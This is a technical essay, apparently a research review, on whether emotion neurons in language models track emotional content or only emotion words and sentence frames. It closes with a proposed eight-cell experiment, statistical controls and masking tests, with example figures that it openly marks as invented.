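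Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used activation patching on a 12-layer model to separate the processing of sentiment words from the integration of context. In the first four layers, the effect of a sentiment word hardly depended on the surrounding sentence; the measure of variation was 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the remaining layers. Hatua also concludes that the last four layers integrate context such as negation and sarcasm. However, the method makes a late peak likely, because sentiment was measured with a probe on the final layer and patching that layer directly replaces the probe's input. Simple word swaps, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", also had their largest effect in the last layer, although they don't change the context.

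### Sarcasm and reported speech

Sarcastic remarks use pleasant words to express displeasure. A proper test would keep the remark the same and change the situation, but Hatua changed the wording from "amazing weather" to "decent weather" in the sarcastic sentences.

The result of such a test would also depend on how researchers measure emotion in the model. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model's activations to control a robot's face, scores pleasantness at every token. It takes the output vectors of 50 very pleasant and 50 very unpleasant words, draws a line between the two averages and measures where the final-layer activation falls along it. That activation also determines the next word, so a lower score for a compliment that followed bad news could mean either that the model had detected the sarcasm or that it was predicting a less pleasant next word.

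Chen and colleagues played sarcastic and ironic clips to five speech models. None identified the speaker's emotion from the recording alone more often than the 39.0% achieved by always choosing the most common label. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 38.5%. Studying its neurons would be a poor way to learn about sarcastic anger, because a neuron can't reveal much about an emotion that the model doesn't recognise.

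Reported speech raises the question of whose emotion a neuron responds to. "Maria said that Tom was furious" conveys Tom's anger but nothing about Maria's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues' closest test used 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When the text returned to the person introduced first, for example with "her", activation along the direction for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low. A detector of the current word wouldn't respond to "her", but the scenarios had named both emotions, so the model could have retrieved each person's emotion word.

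### Words with a new definition

A text can also keep a familiar word but give it a new meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used this idea in a test modelled on the Stroop task. In the classic task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, and the word's usual meaning interferes.

In Wang's version, a glossary might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", and the familiar associate is "hospital". The model's preference for the correct answer is

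*S* = log *P*(forest) − log *P*(hospital).

Wang then replaced "doctor" with words that have weaker associations, such as "class", and kept the two answers the same. Interference is the average *S* for these neutral words minus *S* for "doctor". In Gemma 2 2B, it was 16.64 minus 8.03, or 8.61. With "doctor", the model still strongly favored "forest", but the old meaning weakened that preference.

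Average interference was positive in all 11 models that Wang tested, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. Since the formula uses natural logarithms, the old meaning typically reduced the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference was largest for arbitrary redefinitions (3.97), such as "apple" for "river", and smallest for opposites (1.16), such as "small" for "big". Except with opposites, interference was greater when the model initially favored the familiar answer more strongly.

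None of the redefined words concerned emotions, but researchers could easily adapt the design. Suppose a glossary defines "furious" as "wooden" and the text then describes a furious table. A neuron that detects the word would be as active as usual, while one that responds to angry content should be much less active. Wang's results suggest that the second neuron might still activate somewhat, because a word's old associations persist even when the model follows the new definition. A fair test would therefore compare a neuron's activation on the redefined "furious" with its activation on "furious" in the ordinary sense and on a neutral word that the glossary also defines as "wooden".

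Wang ran patching experiments on opposites in five small models. Copying activations from the neutral prompt at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning and the later use of the word) restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference. When Wang took the activation for the new meaning from an unrelated example, the familiar answer still became less likely, but the preference for the correct one recovered less. So suppressing an old meaning and maintaining a new one seem to be partly separate processes. An anger neuron that becomes less active on the redefined "furious" would show only that the old meaning has weakened.

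### Shared and language-specific neurons

Rewording a text within one language is a milder control than translating it. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used short accounts of the same events, rewritten in different tones and for different audiences. The difference between positive and negative accounts pointed in a similar direction across most layers of the three models tested. But the rewritten accounts still describe the same event, so they probably share many words, an overlap that translation mostly removes.

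Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, looked for emotion neurons that work across languages. They took XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, trained it further to sort English texts into joy, love, anger, fear, sadness and neutral, and then gave it texts in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene. Their "neurons" are the 768 values of the vector that summarises a whole text in the second-to-last layer, not feed-forward neurons.

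Singh and colleagues standardised the activations within each language, then called a unit "polyglot" if its average for an emotion was above 0.5 in all four languages and "monolingual" if it was high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units were polyglot, 35% were monolingual, and the rest were weakly active. Arabic had 111 monolingual units, Japanese 98 and Slovene 13. Average activations for the same emotion correlated at 0.94 between Dutch and Slovene and at 0.77 between Dutch and Arabic.

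A polyglot unit, which responds to the same emotion in several languages, is unlikely to be detecting one word form. The word "furious" doesn't appear in Japanese or Arabic text, and a detector of the frame "I am so ___ that ___" would have little to respond to there either. Emojis and borrowed words are exceptions because they can be the same in every language, but researchers could remove them before running the test.

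But a polyglot unit could still be responding to emotion words in every language rather than to emotion. Multilingual models learn to represent words and their translations in similar ways, so a unit that responds to "furious" may also respond to the German "wütend" without any further learning. A unit that detects anger words across languages would meet the definition of a polyglot unit as easily as one that detects anger. Testing units on translations of texts without emotion words, such as Keeman's vignettes, would help distinguish the two.

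Monolingual units are no easier to interpret. A unit that is active only for anger in Arabic might respond to an Arabic idiom, as Singh and colleagues suggest, or to topics that happen to be common in the angry Arabic texts.

The study's other limits make the percentages uncertain. XLM-R was not very accurate. Its F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were between 0.35 and 0.44, where a perfect score is 1. Singh and colleagues report no baseline with shuffled labels, so we don't know how many units would count as polyglot by chance. Training the model to classify emotions also pushes units near the output to separate the six labels, so some polyglot units may reflect that training. The researchers didn't mask any units, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

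### An emotion subspace across languages

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) studied general language models without training them to classify emotions. They gave the models neutral English sentences and versions rewritten to express particular emotions. From the models' average activations on these sentences, they extracted the main directions of variation, which together form an emotion subspace. They then compared this subspace with activations on eight collections of texts by human writers. The collections cover six languages (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French), although the number given in the abstract is five.

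The average activation for an emotion in the human texts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.93 with the average for the same emotion in the rewritten sentences, depending on the model. This suggests that the models represent an emotion similarly across languages and kinds of text. However, average activations often point in similar directions whatever the texts are about, as Jeong's and Keeman's results showed. To judge how strong the evidence is, we would need the cosine similarity for mismatched emotions, such as anger in Hindi and joy in English.

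Linear probes gave less uniform results. The accuracies below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The collections use different sets of labels, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Texts | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish tweets | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Hindi short stories | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| German plays | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Italian social media comments | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| French texts for children | 0.39 | 0.60 |

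The instruction-tuned model also scored 0.11 on the English tweets from the same collection, so the low score for Spanish has little to do with the language. Other results also vary with the model. For the German plays, the distances between texts were highly distorted in 71% of the instruction-tuned model's layers. The subspace seems to exist in several languages, but Reichman and colleagues' term "universal" is too strong.

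A shared subspace, like a polyglot unit, could represent either emotional content or a multilingual emotion vocabulary. It is also weak evidence about single neurons. Reichman and colleagues scored each neuron by how well its highest activation in a text predicted the emotion, and found that emotional information was spread widely over neurons and layers. They conclude that the models have no small group of emotion neurons, and that emotions are easy to tell apart because many general-purpose neurons each contribute a little.

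## An experiment that would separate content, words and frames

None of the studies discussed so far recorded single neurons while varying an emotion, the words for it and the sentence frame independently. The design proposed here would do that. Most of its parts have precedents in published work on language models, brain imaging or statistics, but the numbers in its examples are invented. It uses anger as its example and would suit the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Lee and colleagues searched.

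### Eight kinds of sentence

The texts vary independently in whether they convey anger, contain the word "furious", and use the frame "I am so ___ that ___", which gives eight combinations.

| Conveys anger | Contains "furious" | Uses the frame | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | "I am so furious with my brother that I can't look at him." |
| yes | yes | no | "My brother's letter left me furious." |
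| yes | no | yes | "I am so close to hitting my brother that I have to leave the room." |
| yes | no | no | "My brother spent my daughter's savings, and I threw his suitcase into the street." |
| no | yes | yes | "I am so far from furious with my brother that I am cooking him dinner." |
| no | yes | no | "My brother typed the word 'furious' into his crossword." |
| no | no | yes | "I am so close to my brother's house that I can walk there." |
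| no | no | no | "My brother's house is a short walk from mine." |

Comparing ordinary angry text with neutral text mostly means comparing the first row with the last, so all three factors change at once. The other six rows show which of them matters.

The hardest cells to write are those with the word but no anger. A writer can deny the emotion ("far from furious"), mention the word without using it (the crossword) or use it in another sense ("a furious pace"). Each option has a weakness. With a denial, a neuron in an early layer may respond to "furious" before the model has processed the denial. A word in quotation marks is unusual in itself, and a furious pace still suggests some violence. The texts should include all three in equal numbers, so that no conclusion depends on only one of them.

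The experiment needs many sets of eight sentences, with different situations, anger words and frames, because the sentences within any one set also differ in length and in many other words.

For each text, the researcher would record two activations per neuron. The first is the strongest at any token, positive or negative, which would catch a neuron that is active only at "furious". The second is the activation at the end of a neutral sentence added to every text, such as "It was four o'clock." A neuron can distinguish the texts at that point only if attention has carried information forward from the earlier words.

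### What each kind of neuron would do

These eight cells can't show whether a neuron responds only to "furious" or to every emotion word. Testing that requires replacing "furious" with other words: a near-synonym such as "livid", a word for a different emotion such as "terrified", and an unrelated word such as "slippery". The unrelated word should be as common as "furious" and split into as many tokens, because a neuron might respond to rare words or to words with many tokens.

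The crossword sentence is the best place for these replacements, since typing "terrified" into a crossword doesn't suggest that anyone is afraid. Denials would work less well because a sentence like "I am far from delighted" contains a happy word but suggests displeasure.

The table shows how much each comparison would change the activation of an idealised neuron whose full response is 1.

| The neuron detects | Anger or no anger | "Furious" or not | Frame or not | "Livid" or unrelated word | "Terrified" or unrelated word |
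|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry content | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "furious" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All anger words | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The whole emotion vocabulary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The frame "I am so ___ that ___" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Furious", but only when someone is angry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in the last row responds to "furious" only when the word is used for anger, so it is active in just two of the eight cells. Anger raises its activation by 1 when the word is present and has no effect when the word is absent. Averaging over the other factors hides this dependence, because anger and the word each appear to contribute 0.5, as if the neuron responded partly to each. The analysis therefore has to include the interaction between anger and the word as well as the three average effects.

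*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of error, and this design tests for both. A neuron that represents a concept should be active on all texts that express the concept and only on those. Angry texts without anger words test whether an anger neuron fails to activate when it should, and calm texts with anger words test whether it activates when it shouldn't.

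Their results show why both tests are necessary. They took 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL for which GPT-4 had written descriptions that seemed to predict their activity very well. Only 64% of the new sentences they wrote to fit the descriptions activated the corresponding neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The original scores had missed such failures because they were based on only ten excerpts per neuron, including five of those that activated it most.

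### A neuron that is mostly a word detector

Suppose that the word "furious" adds 0.8 to a neuron's activation, angry content adds 0.1 and the frame adds 0.05. If these effects add up and its activation is otherwise zero, the neuron's activations are as follows.

| Text | With the frame | Without the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, with "furious" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Anger, without "furious" | 0.15 | 0.10 |
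| No anger, with "furious" | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| No anger, without "furious" | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The neuron's response to ordinary angry text is 0.95 higher than its response to neutral text, so a study with only those two kinds of text would report that the neuron is strongly selective for anger. Angry content accounts for 0.1 of this difference, or about 11%. In the full design, the researcher measures that contribution by subtracting the average of the other four cells (0.425) from the average of the four cells with angry content (0.525).

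Researchers who used only texts without anger words and kept the frame constant would also find a difference of 0.1. With enough texts, this difference would be statistically significant, and they could truthfully report that the neuron responds to anger even without anger words. But they would not learn that it responds eight times as strongly to the word. Comparing the size of the content effect with the word and frame effects is therefore more informative than testing whether it differs from zero.

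To conclude that a neuron is a pure word detector, the researcher would likewise have to show that even the upper end of the plausible range for the content effect is small, for example below a tenth of the word effect. Finding no significant content effect isn't enough, because the experiment might have been too small to detect one.

### Matching the texts

The texts in each cell must match its label, and only human readers can confirm that they do. For each text, a panel would say which emotion the main character feels, if any, and how strong it is. No panel has yet checked Keeman's vignettes this way.

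Anger words can make anger seem more intense. Suppose readers rate the intensity of anger at 8 out of 10 in the angry texts that contain "furious" and at 5 in those that don't. A neuron that perfectly tracked intensity would be more active on the texts with the word, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to vocabulary. The writer should revise the texts until the ratings match.

The angry and calm texts should also contain the same number of words that people associate with anger. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built word lists that could be used to count them. The lists cover 26 emotions and draw on a public project in which people name the words that a cue word brings to mind. The English lists average about 290 words per emotion, far more than a list of emotion terms would contain.

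Even a long list will miss some clues. Keeman reports that 6.0% of the words in his emotional vignettes are in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, compared with 7.1% in the neutral versions, yet VADER could still partly separate the two. A stricter check is to train a classifier only on the texts' word counts and test it on sets it hasn't seen. If its AUROC for anger is well above 0.5, the words still predict the label and the texts need more work. Revising the texts until one classifier fails may remove only the clues that classifier uses, so the final check should use a different one.

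Pairs of texts that contain exactly the same words would remove the problem completely:

- "His brother had returned the receipts and kept the savings. He put down the phone."
- "His brother had returned the savings and kept the receipts. He put down the phone."

Only the first text gives the man a reason to be angry. Any classifier based on word counts must give both texts the same score. The last sentence is the same in both, so if a neuron's activation at the final token differs between them, it must depend on the order of the earlier words.

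Brain researchers use similar sentences. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* gives the example of "the surfer sees the violinist" and "the violinist sees the surfer", which have the same words but different meanings.

A neuron could still respond to the phrase "kept the savings". A second pair that reverses the phrase's association with anger would test for this. "The bank had lost the receipts and kept the savings" is good news, but "The bank had lost the savings and kept the receipts" is not. A neuron that responds to the phrase would be more active on the angry text in the first pair but on the calm text in the second. Such pairs are hard to write for some emotions and can't replace the eight cells, but even a few dozen would be valuable.

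### Choosing and testing the neurons

The researcher should use one group of texts to choose the neurons and another to measure the three effects. Using the same texts for both is what *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis, or "double dipping".

One sensible way to choose the neurons is to apply the entropy rule to dialogues like those of Lee and colleagues, which would test the neurons behind the original claim. Another is to look for neurons that respond to content by adapting a method from *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026). To find feed-forward neurons that respond to grammar, that study calculated a *t*-statistic for each neuron, which measures the average difference in activation between acceptable and unacceptable sentences relative to the uncertainty in that difference. It kept the top 5% of neurons. For anger, the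 comparison would be between angry and calm texts with the same word and frame.

The test texts need new words and frames as well as new sentences. If "furious" is in the selection texts, then "fury" and "infuriated" shouldn't be in the test texts. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026), which studied emotion words, also avoided splitting words with related meanings between the two groups. That isn't fully possible here, because all anger words have related meanings. A neuron that detects the whole anger vocabulary will therefore pass the test with new anger words, and only the cells without anger words can show that it depends on vocabulary.

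#### Texts as a random sample

A language model with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it processes a text, apart from tiny numerical differences, so running it again on the same text adds no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of texts, since another writer would have chosen other situations and frames.

Ignoring this kind of uncertainty can produce false positives in brain imaging. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reanalysed recordings from 111 people who had looked at ten angry and ten fearful faces. The standard analysis treated the people, but not the faces, as a sample from a larger population. In that analysis, the amygdala, a brain region associated with emotion, responded more to angry faces than to fearful ones, with a *z*-score of 3.3. When the researchers treated the faces as a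 sample too, the score fell to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance. In their simulations, the standard analysis produced false positives up to 65% of the time at a threshold meant to allow 5%.

Statisticians call a factor "random" if its levels are a sample from a larger population, and *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons* explains how to include stimuli in this way. For the proposed experiment, let *C*, *W* and *F* be 1 if a text has angry content, an anger word and the frame, and 0 otherwise. The model for one neuron's activation is

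*a* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*F* + interactions + *s* + *w* + *f* + error.

The coefficients *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the effects of content, word and frame. The terms *s*, *w* and *f* allow each situation, anger word and frame to raise or lower the activation by its own amount. The model should also let the content effect differ between situations, because a neuron may respond to anger about theft but not to anger about an insult.

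A thousand sentences built from three frames sample only three frames, and writing another thousand from the same three won't show whether the result holds for a fourth. Anger words are a partial exception because English has a limited number of them, and an experiment that used nearly all of them would not be relying on a sample.

#### How many texts

The 8-billion-parameter model has 458,752 neurons. If the researcher tested each at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 23,000 would pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 458,752, or about 1.1 in 10 million. An effect would then have to be about 5.3 times its standard error to pass.

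Suppose the invented neuron's content effect of 0.1 varies between sets of eight sentences with a standard deviation of 0.2. With *N* sets, its standard error is 0.2/√*N*. The experiment would need about 150 sets, or 1,200 sentences, to give the effect an 80% chance of passing. That is far fewer texts than the 293,715 dialogues that Lee and colleagues used, but each sentence takes much more care to write.

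The test needs fewer sets if the researcher chooses the neurons in advance. With only the 1,882 neurons that Lee and colleagues selected for anger, the threshold would be about 2.7 in 100,000, and about 100 sets would be enough. These estimates treat the sets as independent, so they are too low if many sets share the same few words or frames.

#### Shuffled labels and random neurons

For the shuffled-label baseline, the researcher has to shuffle labels only within pairs of texts that have the same situation, word and frame. The researcher would randomly choose which text in each pair to call angry, then repeat the whole selection and test. Shuffling labels freely between cells would also break the link between anger and anger words, so a word detector would beat the baseline.

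*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of restricted shuffle. It trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether copying them into another run would lead to the right answer. Whether copying worked depended partly on how far the model had got in its reasoning, so the study shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was still 0.284 higher on average with real labels than with shuffled ones, so position alone couldn't explain the probes' success.

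If the researcher trains a probe on a group of neurons, a further control can check whether the probe could succeed by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word a random label and tested whether a probe could learn those labels too. A linear probe scored 97.2% at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so almost all of its success could have come from memorising words. For anger, the researcher could put "furious" and "enraged" in one made-up category and "livid" and "seething" in another. A probe that learns these categories easily could also learn to recognise anger from a list of words.

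*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on this control's random labels must come from the probe, since the activations may already contain what the probe needs. Its own method scored 74.48% on random labels, although other evidence suggested that the method learned little by itself. This matters less for the emotion dispute, because a high score is a warning either way that the probe has access to the identity of the words.

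The last baseline is random neurons, matched to the selected ones by layer, activity and influence on the output. The researcher could draw many such groups and compare the selected neurons with the best group as well as the average. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, applied a similarly strict standard when using language models to predict brain recordings. Positive predictions were common, but only 67 of 432 results also beat the controls, including the strongest one available.

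### Masking in both directions

The tests so far measure what the neurons respond to. To find out what the model uses them for, the researcher would use texts with anger words to select one group of neurons and texts without those words to select another, then mask each group and measure how much accuracy drops on both kinds of text.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used this crossed design for grammar. They masked the units they had found for ordinary grammar, then those for rules based on word position, and tested the models on both kinds of rule each time. In each layer, they masked the same number of units from both groups, replacing activations with their averages rather than with zero. Each group generally mattered more for its own kind of rule. This pattern was clear in Llama 3.1 but not in Llama 2 or the smallest model.

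For anger, the results might look like this.

| Neurons masked | Loss on texts with anger words | Loss on texts without anger words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on texts with anger words | 30 points | 4 points |
| Chosen on texts without anger words | 10 points | 22 points |
| Random neurons | 1 point | 3 points |

These figures would indicate that the model relies on partly different neurons for the two kinds of text. If disabling either group lowered accuracy on both kinds by about 20 points, the neurons chosen on texts with anger words would also matter for anger conveyed without them, so they couldn't all be word detectors.

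The crossed design also deals with a problem that affects masking in one direction. Anger is probably harder to recognise without anger words, so any disturbance may do more damage on texts that lack them. To measure specialisation, the researcher can take the first group's extra loss on texts with anger words (30 − 4 = 26) and subtract the second group's (10 − 22 = −12), which gives 38. If the harder texts added 5 points to both groups' losses in the right-hand column, the result would still be 38. The subtraction removes this effect only if it is equal for both groups, so it would help to use texts on which the intact model is about equally confident.

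The two groups will probably share some neurons. The researcher should mask these shared neurons separately, since they are the best candidates for neurons that respond to anger however the text conveys it. The researcher must also count how often the masked model wrongly answers "anger" on calm texts, to check whether masking makes the model less likely to give that answer regardless of the text.

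Activation patching on the pairs with identical words would be a more demanding test. The researcher would run the model on the text in which the brother kept the savings, copy the selected neurons' activations at the last token into the model's run on the other text, and ask the model whether the man is angry. If the answer changed to yes, the neurons would carry information about the situation that isn't in the list of words. Copying the activations between two texts in which the man is equally angry should not change the answer.

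Huang and colleagues ran comparable tests on GPT-2 XL. In one, they copied activations from a prompt about one place into a prompt about another, to see whether the model would name the first place's capital. They found no task in which changing one neuron reliably changed the answer. Groups of hundreds of neurons had an effect, and in the first layer, 20% of the neurons accounted for 80% of that effect. An emotion test should therefore patch groups of different sizes, and a failure with one neuron would be weak evidence of what that neuron responds to.

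### The objection that no text is free of telltale words

A sceptic could argue that the cells without anger words are impossible to write. Readers have to infer anger from the words in the text, such as "hitting", "spent" and "savings", and a model that has read billions of sentences will have learned which of these tend to occur near "furious". Keeman concedes a version of this for loathing. A story that describes a child as a "scheduling problem" contains no word for disgust, but a model may still associate such dehumanising language with disgust.

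This is a strong objection to the claim that a text without emotion words contains no lexical clues. It also counts against treating success on such texts as proof that a model infers emotions from events. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that a neuron responds to anger when no anger word is present, which allows for other clues.

It also doesn't refute the claim that a neuron responds to more than which words a text contains. Testing that claim requires the clues to be equally common in the angry and calm texts, but they don't have to be absent. The two sentences about the receipts and the savings contain every clue equally often, so a neuron that responds to a sum of word associations must respond equally to both.

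The sceptic could reply that the neuron has learned associations with phrases, and then with longer sequences and their order. Each version can be tested, just as the sentences about the bank test "kept the savings". But if the explanation eventually has to include who took what from whom, whether it belonged to them and whether they gave it back, it describes the content.

### The objection that meaning is word use

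The other, more philosophical objection is that a language model trained only on text encounters anger only in writing, so all it can learn is how words occur together. On this view, the distinction between "meaning" and "word use" seems to make no sense for such a model, and no experiment could separate them.

Even if this is right, a neuron that detects the word "furious" still differs from one that detects anger. Huang and colleagues show how to state the difference in terms of text alone. They define the meaning of a description as the set of all strings that fit it, because language models process only strings of characters. On this definition, an anger neuron is active on strings that convey anger, and a word detector is active on strings that contain "furious". "My brother typed the word 'furious' into his crossword" belongs only to the second set. The experiment can test which set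 better matches the neuron's activity, whatever one thinks about meaning. People still have to decide which strings convey anger, which is another reason to use a panel of readers.

Research on people suggests that the emotional similarity of words is partly independent of how they are used. *Independency of Coding for Affective Similarities and for Word Co-occurrences* compared brain activity with two measures of word similarity, one based on emotional qualities and the other on the contexts in which words occur. The two measures were only weakly correlated, and each was independently related to activity in the same part of the temporal lobe. But people also learn about emotions from experience, so the two may be more closely linked in a language model.

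The objection does suggest that the effects of words and content may not simply add up. Keeman draws on the theory that people construct emotion categories partly through language, and argues that emotion words help models tell emotions apart because the words are part of what forms categorical emotional meaning. If so, many neurons might respond most strongly when a text has both angry content and an anger word, and the interaction between content and words would be as important in the analysis as their separate effects.

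The two objections therefore defeat different claims.

| Claim about a neuron | If every emotional text has telltale words | If meaning is only word use |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to anger in texts without anger words | survives | survives |
| It responds to anger in texts without any lexical clue | defeated | survives |
| It distinguishes angry from calm texts that contain the same words | survives | survives |
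| It represents anger as something beyond all patterns of word use | survives | defeated |

A monitor for angry messages requires only that the first claim be true, though the monitor would be harder to fool if the third were also true. The fourth claim matters for whether a model understands anger the way a person does, and no list of selective neurons could establish that.
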